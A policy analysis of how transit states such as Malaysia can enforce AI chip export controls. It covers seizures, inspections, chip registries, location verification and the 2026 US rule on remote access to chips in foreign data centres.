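Prosecutors find actual knowledge hard to prove, because a careful smuggler avoids asking questions. A suspicion standard is better if the law defines it by facts a court can check. The same guideline lists warning signs such as new companies placing large orders, shell companies, and orders for far more chips than a data centre seems to need. According to WorldECR, American guidance from May 2025 adds customers who began ordering advanced chips only after October 2022, and commercial quantities going to home addresses.

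Strict liability, which applies whatever the trader knew, is simplest for customs but harsh on a freight company that carries a sealed container with false papers. The draft clause's defence of reasonable inquiry shifts the burden without punishing such a company. Malaysia's 2010 text already offers a model, giving a similar defence to brokers who should have suspected a weapons use. For listed goods, it punishes an unintentional breach, but more lightly than a deliberate one.

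#### National grounds or a foreign licence

A rule that forbids whatever the United States has not licensed would be easy to update and would please the US government. But it would change whenever the United States reversed its policy, and it would invite China's objection to American jurisdiction abroad. It would also fall outside GATT Article XX(d), the exception for enforcing a country's own laws.

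Malaysia's directive avoids some of these problems. Its thresholds are technical, and despite the press statement it is not limited to American chips. This helps because "US origin" is a poor description of an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan. But the directive still relies on foreign law, because it requires a re-export licence with every permit application. Under the 2010 text, an application lapses if the applicant fails to supply a document that the authority has requested. An American refusal could therefore end a Malaysian application before any Malaysian official had considered it. The assessment form is more flexible and requires the American licence only "if applicable". The law should treat a foreign licence as evidence about the end user and leave the decision to the national authority.

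The ground about broken promises is meant to fill the gap in Singapore's fraud law. Gigabyte says its customers signed agreements not to resell to restricted destinations. If national law enforced such agreements for listed chips, it would catch a buyer who was honest at the start but resold later. The rule would protect suppliers from any country, and Article XX(d) expressly mentions preventing deceptive practices. The provision would reduce the diplomatic risk but not remove it, because China would still notice that the promises mostly come from American policy.

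A wider Malaysian control would also need a different justification at the WTO. Malaysia's notification cites the protection of life and health, the security exception and Resolution 1540. All three suit a rule about weapons of mass destruction, but only the security exception has much relevance to sales to a commercial buyer in Shanghai.

#### Penalties and seizure

An individual who deliberately breaches section 12 of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to RM10 million, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. The Act originally set minimum penalties, but an amendment in 2017 replaced them with maximums and allowed officials to settle some cases for a payment, according to MITI's *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall* (2017). The amendment also made end-use statements optional (Conventus Law, 2017), although they are often the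 best evidence that someone lied about the end use.

A fixed maximum fine works poorly for chips, because a single consignment can be worth more than the fine. The RM20 million maximum is about $4.9 million at late-2026 exchange rates. The 27 servers in the Greg Lui indictment were worth about $7.6 million, so a company that got them all to China and paid the maximum fine could still profit. Singapore's strategic goods law caps the fine for a first offence at S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is higher, which would be about $22.8 million for the same servers. But Singapore Customs can also settle an offence for S$10,000 or less.

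Seizure probably matters more than the fine, since a smuggler who loses the servers loses the investment. Malaysia's 2010 law lets officers search premises and vehicles, seize goods linked to an offence, and recall a ship or aircraft that has already left. It also shields the state from damages claims over seizures, which makes officers more willing to act but leaves innocent traders to bear the cost of delays. In October 2026, customs seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that had allegedly been declared as electronic components.

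Accurately labelled goods are harder to detain. According to MITI's FAQ, customs officers who question whether an item is strategic will let the export proceed while officials evaluate it. A crate of AI servers may reach Shanghai before the evaluation is finished. The statute should include a power to detain goods during the evaluation, with a short deadline so that lawful shipments do not wait for weeks.

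## Finding diverted chips and servers

The power to detain goods helps only if officers know which shipments to detain. A transit state can look for diversion before cargo arrives, while it is at the border, and after a buyer has installed the servers.

Two papers from 2026 compare the available methods. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rated ten methods that American regulators and companies could introduce within about a year. They rated how reliably each would detect three kinds of violator: well-funded buyers linked to a state, companies hiding behind shell firms, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. They based the ratings on their own judgment and did not test the methods.

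Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed proposals published since 2022 and sorted 20 mechanisms by technical readiness, taking the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The paper's main finding is that the tools most important for treaties on AI development, such as on-chip meters that count computations, are the least ready. Finding diverted hardware is easier, because inspectors can already visit data centres, and chip registries and software-based location checks need engineering work but no new research.

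| Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Readiness (Ansari) | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Not rated | Exporters, carriers, resellers |
| On-site inspection | High | Deployable now | Data-centre owner, host government |
| Video inspection | Medium | Not rated | Data-centre owner |
| Short-notice return of selected chips | High | Not rated | Chip owner, courier, receiving office |
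| Chip registry | Not rated separately | Near-term | Manufacturers and every later seller |
| Location check by signal delay | High | Near-term | Chip designer, chip owner |

### Choosing which shipments to open

Customs authorities cannot open every shipment, so they usually rank cargo by risk. Carriers and traders file the sender, recipient, description, customs code, weight and value, often before the goods arrive. Software compares these entries with known warning signs, and officers open the shipments that score highest. This costs little per shipment because traders already file the data, but it relies on what they declare.

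Customs codes do little to help officials identify AI servers. Heading 8471 of the international code covers nearly every kind of computer, from laptops to servers with eight H100s. Its six-digit subheadings separate out portable computers weighing up to 10 kilograms but still group AI servers with ordinary office servers. Beyond six digits, each country uses its own codes, so officials in Malaysia and Taiwan cannot easily match their records in more detail. Most computers are also exempt from duty under a World Trade Organization agreement, so customs agencies have little financial reason to check that a trader chose the right code.

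Ansari cites research that uses trade data to find shadow supply chains, partly by tracking trade under customs code 8542. That code covers integrated circuits sold as separate goods, so it misses most AI chips, which are shipped inside servers.

A transit country could add a national customs code for computers containing chips above its control threshold. Honest traders would then identify their own shipments, and officers could concentrate on the rest. Smugglers would still misdescribe their cargo, but officers can compare the description with the cargo's weight and X-ray image, which are harder to falsify. Officers can also check the declared price, although smugglers can understate it. The 27 servers in the Greg Lui indictment cost about $282,000 each, a price that would be unusually high for a box of ordinary components.

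Officials can also trace a sample of chips through invoices, bills of lading and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low because people can forge documents and hide who owns a company. The trail is also long, because Nvidia sells to server makers, which may sell to one of a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. American suppliers are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller planned to divert the chips. American officials would need foreign cooperation to see a Malaysian reseller's books, but Malaysian officials can demand them under their own law. This power is probably the most useful thing a transit state can add to the exporting state's own checks.

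Some of the best information comes from people who saw the shipment leave. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House still has to vote on it, but a transit country could offer its own rewards without waiting.

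### The Kuala Lumpur airport seizures

Malaysian customs officers have stopped shipments of AI servers twice in 2026 in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. On 5 June they found 72 servers worth about $13 million, which the shipper had declared as computer components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. On 15 October they found 30 more, worth about $12.2 million and declared as electric components, the Associated Press (2026) reports. The October servers were worth more than twice as much per server as the June ones, so the two shipments probably contained different models.

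Customs says that the October servers were going from one Asian country to another without the required permit. It suspects that a syndicate was behind five attempted operations, including these two. The goods seized from the syndicate total a little over $25 million, roughly the value of these two shipments, so the other three cases must have involved little hardware. As of late October, customs had called in a Malaysian company to help with the investigation but had not disclosed the chip model, the sender or the destination, which is most likely China.

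Border officers found both shipments by physical inspection. Neither account explains whether a risk score, a tip or luck led them to open the crates. The reason matters because a method that relies on tips will miss smugglers whom nobody reports. The false declarations also gave customs grounds to seize the shipments, which it might not have had if they had been accurately labelled and sent to a commercial buyer. Location checks built into the chips would not have helped, because they work only when a chip is running and connected to a network.

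### Visits, video and return requests

Once a buyer has installed the servers, inspectors can visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the company first send its licence, a map of its racks, a list of serial numbers and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then check a random sample of machines against the list, photograph them and report any discrepancy.

Visits take a lot of staff time. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would leave the agency short of resources. They would reserve visits for risky exports and let accredited private auditors do some of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet. American inspectors also need the host government's consent. A transit state can send its own inspectors if its law gives them access, for example as a condition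 of a data centre's operating licence.

Dummy servers can fool inspectors, which was allegedly their purpose in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald note that, according to the indictment, the replicas did not work but carried copied labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Inspectors should check identities against the list they received in advance and confirm that the machines run. They can also verify an advanced chip electronically using a secret key stored inside it, which a copied sticker cannot reproduce.

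Inspecting by video is cheaper than visiting in person. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras, as nuclear inspectors do, or direct an employee with a camera to a rack the auditor chooses on the spot. Video is less reliable because the operator controls the building and could stage or fake what the auditor sees. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using it between visits or to follow up on a warning sign.

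One unusual proposal is the random return request. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Staff would verify the chips and send them back. Inspectors would not have to travel, but the embassy would need secure storage and people who could recognise counterfeits. Owners would temporarily lose the use of their chips unless BIS lent them spares. Returns would be harder with newer hardware because Nvidia's 72-chip racks hold four chips to a tray, and an owner might have to ship the whole tray.

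### What might have caught the Lui shipments

A timely visit might have exposed the alleged scheme in the Lui case. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026, and an FBI official alleged that the Chinese government was the customer. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) lists three charges: conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* notes that Lui is presumed innocent and faces up to 20 years in prison on each conspiracy count and up to ten for smuggling.

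Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought servers through his company, Earthmade Computer, and gave the manufacturers documents naming end users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Freight companies then allegedly sent the servers on to China. Lui ordered the 27 H100 servers in January 2024. After they reached Kuala Lumpur, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

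A border inspection would have done little at the time, because Malaysia's permit requirement began only in July 2025. But if the indictment is right, anyone who had asked the named end user to show the servers a few weeks after delivery would have found them missing. The payments were another warning sign, because shipping companies do not normally pay for their customers' servers. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, and a supplier or bank could have asked why the money did not come from a data centre.

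The email suggests that at least one Malaysian official learned where the servers had gone. It is unclear why the official received it or whether anyone told the US government. If nobody did, the simplest fix would have been to give Malaysian officials an agreed contact for reporting suspected breaches of American licences.

### Serial numbers and registries

Serial numbers can show where a server was last sold even if nobody inspected it on the way. Gigabyte used them to trace one of its racks, which held 72 Blackwell chips and was found in Shanghai. Three days after Bloomberg reported the discovery on 27 November 2026, Gigabyte said it had matched the serial numbers to its late-2025 shipments to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The company did not know how the equipment had reached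 Shanghai.

The trace took three days once someone had the numbers, but getting them took about a year and depended on journalists. Gigabyte believes it made further small shipments to the same customer in the meantime. As of 30 November, neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted the company. A supplier's sales records identify the last buyer the supplier knows about, who may have diverted the rack or sold it to someone who did.

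A registry would track chips after their first sale. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, propose registering chips and data centres, with random visits to check that each registered owner still has its chips. They would start with a census based on chip makers' records. They expect high coverage because relatively few large companies hold most of these chips, and they think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. They also expect the registry to cost little to run.

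As with Belfield's registry, small resellers would be the main difficulty, since dishonest ones have an incentive to file false entries. Ansari also notes that a government could misuse a registry, since it would reveal who owns valuable computing equipment and where it is. Access rules would have to protect that information while still letting inspectors see it.

If Malaysia had required Gigabyte's customer to register the rack's location, an inspector could have asked to see the rack in early 2026. A software location check might have been quicker, raising an alarm when someone switched the rack on in Shanghai, provided the software was active and connected.

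### How many inspections are enough

Random visits deter diversion only if they are likely to detect it. Suppose a country has 100 registered data-centre sites, and five of them have each lost one rack to diversion. Inspectors choose sites at random, visit each at most once a year without warning, and always notice a missing rack.

The chance that the first visit finds nothing is 95/100. If it finds nothing, 94 of the remaining 99 sites are complete, so the chance that the second visit also finds nothing is 94/99, then 93/98 for the third, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that every visit finds nothing, which is 10.1% after 36 visits and 9.3% after 37. The country therefore needs 37 visits a year for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing rack.

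| Diverted racks, each from a different site | Visits needed among 100 sites |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 69 |
| 5 | 37 |
| 10 | 20 |

If all five racks came from the same site, inspectors would need 90 visits, the same number as for a single rack. Random visits are therefore good at detecting widespread diversion but poor at finding one dishonest operator.

Inspectors would need 74 visits instead of 37 to find one of the five racks if dummy servers fooled them half the time. If customs data or tips narrowed the search to 20 sites that included all five racks, seven visits would be enough. In a country with few inspectors, better targeting would probably help more than extra staff.

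All of this depends on an accurate registry. Inspectors cannot notice that a rack is missing from a site if it was never recorded there, and a buyer who never registered a site would not be in the sample. Even if inspectors discovered that a rack was missing, they would still have to trace it.

A similar calculation applies to return requests. Aarne and Petrie calculate the chance of picking at least one bad chip as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of all chips that inspectors sample and n is the number of bad chips. If one 72-chip rack were missing from 100,000 registered chips, inspectors would have to request about 3,100 chips a year for a 90% chance of requesting a missing one. If 1,000 chips were missing, they would have to request about 230.

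Avellar and Grunewald argue that such requests would add little to the work data centres already do. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. This rate supports their argument if inspectors are looking for large-scale diversion, but to find a single diverted rack, inspectors would have to recall about seven times as many chips as operators normally replace.

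### Location checks built into chips

A chip can also report roughly where it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a coded challenge. The chip uses its secret key to answer, and the server measures how long the answer took. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and light needs about 25 milliseconds for the round trip. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shanghai.

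A slow answer proves much less, since ordinary network delays can also cause one. The system therefore works best if owners have to show that their chips are near a landmark, and if a slow or missing answer leads to an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a capable adversary could distort the timing or take over a landmark server. They suggest using many landmarks and comparing the results with a registry.

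They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari estimates less than $1 million in total over several years. Both cite the same earlier study, by Brass and Aarne, so a government would be wise to budget for the higher estimate. Even the top of that annual range is about what the 30 servers seized in October were worth.

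The main drawback for a transit state may be political, because it cannot build the system by itself. Nvidia or another chip designer has to supply the software, and owners have to keep it running. Malaysia, for example, could require data centres to use the system and could host landmark servers, but it would still depend on a foreign company for the chips' keys and software updates.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

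The United States is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the act was part of the Senate's annual defence bill by November, but the administration had not endorsed it.

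Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence package. This was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders, but Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

Sources differ on how much the bill requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists location verification and a duty on chip makers to report credible information about diversion. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the committee's version as light regulation that did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and that let existing security practices count toward compliance. That version also let the commerce secretary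 waive some rules that might harm American competitiveness. According to Eastland, the December version would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

If a company could comply by counting its servers, the bill might add little to the inspections that dummy servers allegedly defeated. Like other US rules, the bill would impose no duty on the Malaysian government, and these accounts don't mention any right for a transit state to see the data.

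On 30 November, without waiting for a law to require it, Nvidia announced that customers outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track where processors are so that the US government can audit them. But the requirement does not cover traders who resell servers without installing them, which is how many of the alleged smuggling schemes worked.

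An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. That objection is now hard to maintain for basic tracking, since researchers have built a rudimentary prototype on the H100 and Nvidia is releasing its own software. It is stronger when a government is willing to take chips apart. Ansari notes that the H100's existing protections were not designed to stop physical attacks. The paper responds that tampering need only be unprofitable for commercial smugglers and leave evidence when a state does it.

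Data-centre owners also worry about security and privacy. A timing check only has to reveal a chip's identity and rough position, but software that manages a whole fleet of chips can collect much more, including how heavily a customer uses them. Any remote function also gives attackers another target. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had such functions.

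Remote shut-off is the most sensitive issue for importing countries, because it would let the United States or an American company disable equipment in Johor during an unrelated dispute. Location checks do not need a shut-off function, so a transit state could accept them on the condition that the software has none. It could also ask for the results to go to its own regulator as well as to Washington. Location checks would still not identify who was renting a rack, so one that never left Johor would pass regardless of the customer.

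## Controlling computing power rented across borders

When a developer in Shanghai rents chips in Johor, no hardware crosses a border. Governments therefore have little to license under traditional export controls, and neither customs inspections nor location checks would reveal anything wrong. A government that wants to control the rental has to regulate either the earlier sale of the chips or the data centre that runs them. The United States now tries to do both from abroad. A transit state can directly regulate data centres on its territory.

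### From cloud guidance to the November 2026 rule

For years BIS told cloud companies that renting out computers was not an export, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three opinions in which BIS worked out the details. In 2009 BIS decided that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer creates data on its machines and sends that data abroad. In 2011 it added that the provider needs no licence for foreign IT staff who can see controlled data on its network. In 2014 it decided that letting customers run software on the provider's servers is not an export of the software, as long as they do not download it.

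The chip controls that began in 2022 left this advice in place. Since January 2026, BIS has required exporters to certify safeguards against unauthorised remote access if they seek case-by-case review of a licence to sell chips such as the H200 to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). That requirement does not cover chips for rent in Malaysia.

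In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that its successor declined to enforce. The rule had moved part of the 2023 restriction on companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries to a different section, and exporters wanted to know whether the restriction still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, so selling H100s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary still required a licence.

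The guidance told genuine data-centre operators that they need not stop using their existing chips because of it. It does not mention rental. This omission makes BIS's later position that the 2023 wording had always covered rental harder to defend, since a document explaining that same restriction was an obvious place to say so.

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

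### How section 744.24 works

The main provision is section 744.24 of the US export regulations. Suppose a server maker in Taipei has an order from a data centre in Johor. To find out whether this section requires a licence, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether the order contains controlled AI chips, servers built around them, or associated software and technology. A foreign-made server counts if it contains such a chip, however small the chip's share of the server's value.
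2. It checks the location. The section covers data centres anywhere outside the United States.
3. It asks whether the data centre serves companies headquartered in Macau or one of the 22 arms-embargoed countries, or companies whose ultimate parent is. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary would count.
4. It adds up the computing power that those companies receive. The seller needs a licence if the total exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP at one data centre or across linked data centres, meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single unit.
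5. It considers what it knows. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask.

The third step also covers indirect service, including cases where a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

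The knowledge test requires the server maker to obtain the checks the data centre runs on its customers and be able to show them to BIS. These checks must establish whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the server maker is presumed to know of a prohibited use until it resolves the doubt. According to National Law Review, BIS explained that the ownership checks should stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

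The checks are wider than the licence requirement. A Singapore start-up whose controlling shareholder lives in Beijing may have no Chinese parent company, but the seller would still learn of the shareholder and have to decide what to do. Holland & Knight think the rule may count someone who controls a company, not just someone who owns it, as its ultimate parent.

The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. If the Johor data centre buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and later rents 800 of them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, so the operator needs the licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. A separate article in National Law Review (2026) explains that a seller that ships without a licence must warn the buyer of this requirement in advance.

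Data centres that already served such companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't define the "significant" computing power that brings an existing service under this deadline, or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reports complaints from regional cloud executives that BIS had set the deadline without publishing instructions on how to apply.

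The main exclusion is for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content. The customer must use the computing power only for that purpose, and the seller must report the arrangement to BIS. An online retailer from China could rent 1,000 H100s in Johor to rank its products, but not if it also used them to run a chatbot.

### What the threshold means in hardware

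An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a rental crosses the 12,000,000 threshold at 758 chips. Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 chips of 54,000 TPP each, or 3,888,000 in total. Three racks provide 11.7 million and four provide 15.6 million, so the fourth rack triggers the requirement.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
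| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is low by earlier American standards. According to National Law Review, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At their rated 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw only about half a megawatt, before cooling and other equipment.

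A renter can train a capable model with 757 H100s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At the same speed per chip, 757 chips would take about five months. Today's largest models need far more computing power, so the threshold is better at preventing the training of frontier models than the training of capable smaller models or the everyday use of finished ones.

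Renters can also stay under the limit by splitting their business among data centres. The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so a company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres without reaching it. Sharing one training run would probably link the three, but running separate jobs might not. However, the rule appears to add together the chips rented by all covered companies at one site, so ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would take a data centre over the threshold.

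Some smaller rentals fall under the older restriction instead. BIS now reads the 2023 wording to mean that a chip is exported "for" a Chinese company if that company is the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. This test has no minimum size. The table applies both tests to H100s that a data centre rents to one Chinese company, assuming the seller knows of the plan and no exclusion applies.

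| Chips rented | Chips in the data centre | Aggregate TPP rented | Above 12 million? | Over half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 400 | 4.7 million | No | Yes |
| 300 | 2,000 | 4.7 million | No | No |
| 700 | 2,000 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 800 | 10,000 | 12.7 million | Yes | No |

Neither test covers the rentals in the second and third rows. Nvidia had earlier told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). That cap would help keep data centres on the permitted side of the 50% test but would not help with the new threshold.

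The largest gap is in the United States. As written, section 744.24 doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in a Virginia data centre, because the chip has not been exported. An American-owned data centre in Johor has no such exemption.

### Whether existing law allows the rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS has its strongest case when someone sells new chips, because goods are moving and BIS has long required licences based on what a buyer will do with them. Its case is weaker for chips that are already in Johor and stay there under the same owner, because BIS has to treat a change of customer as a transfer to cover them.

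WilmerHale questions whether the statute authorizes every part of this. BIS itself had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the bill, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" for training AI models by remote access. A court would not have to accept his reading, but a company challenging the rule would certainly quote it. Companies may struggle to bring a challenge, however, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency rules.

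The bill would settle most of the doubt. It would add remote access to the activities that BIS may license. Remote access would mean a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Items inside the United States are also subject to American export jurisdiction, so the bill could let BIS close the Virginia gap. BIS would still have to write regulations before any controls took effect.

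The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill was in the Senate Banking Committee in March and had not become law as of 18 November. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### What a transit state could require of data centres

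None of this binds the Malaysian government, whose existing international duties concern dangerous or sanctioned users, not ordinary commercial ones. A new agreement or a national statute could require a transit state to register clusters, make operators check their customers, collect reports on large users, and cut off a user's access.

The register that helps inspectors find missing hardware could also help control computing power rented across borders. It would show where the computing power is, but not who uses it.

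The duty to check customers has to fall on whoever controls access to the chips. In a co-location data centre, the building's owner provides space, power and cooling for a tenant's servers, and may have little idea who ultimately uses them. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. YTL Power called reports that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", and said that the American rule did not affect its co-location services.

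WilmerHale reads the rule as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, and it is debatable whether that includes a landlord. A national law could avoid the question by requiring landlords to name their tenants and tenants to name their users.

Reports on large users would let the state add up the computing power that one company rents from several suppliers, which no single supplier can do. If a company rented 700 H100s from each of three Malaysian data centres, the regulator could calculate the total of 2,100 chips, or 33 million TPP. The reports would need to identify ultimate owners, or the company could hide the total by using a different subsidiary for each contract.

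Cutting off a user is technically simple, but the government needs the legal power to order it and a standard for when to use it. A reasonable statute would allow immediate suspension where there is evidence of an imminent attack, and would otherwise give the customer notice and a chance to appeal. Without this procedure, a foreign government could get a competitor's contract cancelled just by making an allegation.

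### Malaysia's instruction and disclosure plan

Malaysia at first treated rental as a private matter but now tells operators to follow the American rule. In June 2025 its trade ministry said local data centres were free to make their own leasing decisions under Malaysian law. On 18 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the new restrictions and Malaysia would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it understood the requirements, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Six days later the government was preparing to advise operators not to host or serve seven companies newly added to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex.

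The Rakyat Post reports that on 30 November Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that the government had directed all operators using chips of five nanometres and below to follow the American rule. Chip sizes in nanometres refer to the generation of manufacturing technology, which is a poor match for the American test of performance. Nvidia's A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, above the 4,800 threshold in the American controls, but TSMC makes it with a seven-nanometre process, so the instruction as reported would not cover it.

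It is also unclear what Malaysian law an operator would break by ignoring the instruction, since the Strategic Trade Act covers the movement of goods. If an American court struck down part of the rule, Malaysian operators would not know whether their own government still expected them to follow it.

The ministry has little information to check compliance with. In a written reply in late November, Johari said that it did not yet have details of operators' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). On 12 November, he had announced a new law that would make data centres disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. Operators would also have to disclose their locations and the identities of operators and large cloud customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data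 center power consumption*. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, after the American deadline.

Electricity figures cannot show whether a chip is being rented, because it uses about the same power whoever the customer is. They are also only a rough guide to the amount of hardware. A cluster whose chips draw 700 kilowatts could contain 1,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each or 700 B200s rated at 1,000 watts each, and the B200s would provide about 60% more TPP. In a 100-megawatt data centre, the half-megawatt that takes a Chinese customer over the American threshold would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

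Power data are more useful for finding chips that have left. Megaspeed's roughly 50,000 unaccounted-for chips would draw around 35 megawatts if they were all H100s. An operator that declared those chips but never used that much electricity would need to explain why, although chips waiting for installation could cause a similar gap. Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use, which would make a sham installation more expensive.

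The disclosure duty will cover only GPUs under American export controls. This spares operators some paperwork, but it means that what the Malaysian register covers will change when the United States revises its list. A fixed performance threshold would avoid this.

### Responses in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and China

Singapore has been more careful than Malaysia to keep its own law separate from the American rule. Two ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies, and discussing with Washington how to give Singapore companies "trusted access" (The Straits Times, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The government does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, repeated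 the government's position that it will investigate breaches of Singapore's own laws (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*), which is a narrower commitment than Malaysia's instruction to operators.

Thailand and Indonesia each have a Megaspeed company on the Entity List. This gives Thailand's commerce ministry, which has promised to work against circumvention, and the Indonesian government reason to find out who uses Megaspeed's chips. Indonesia could make customer checks a condition of data-centre licences without first building the export permit system it lacked in 2025. Brazil could do the same. Section 744.24 applies to a data centre in São Paulo on the same terms as one in Johor.

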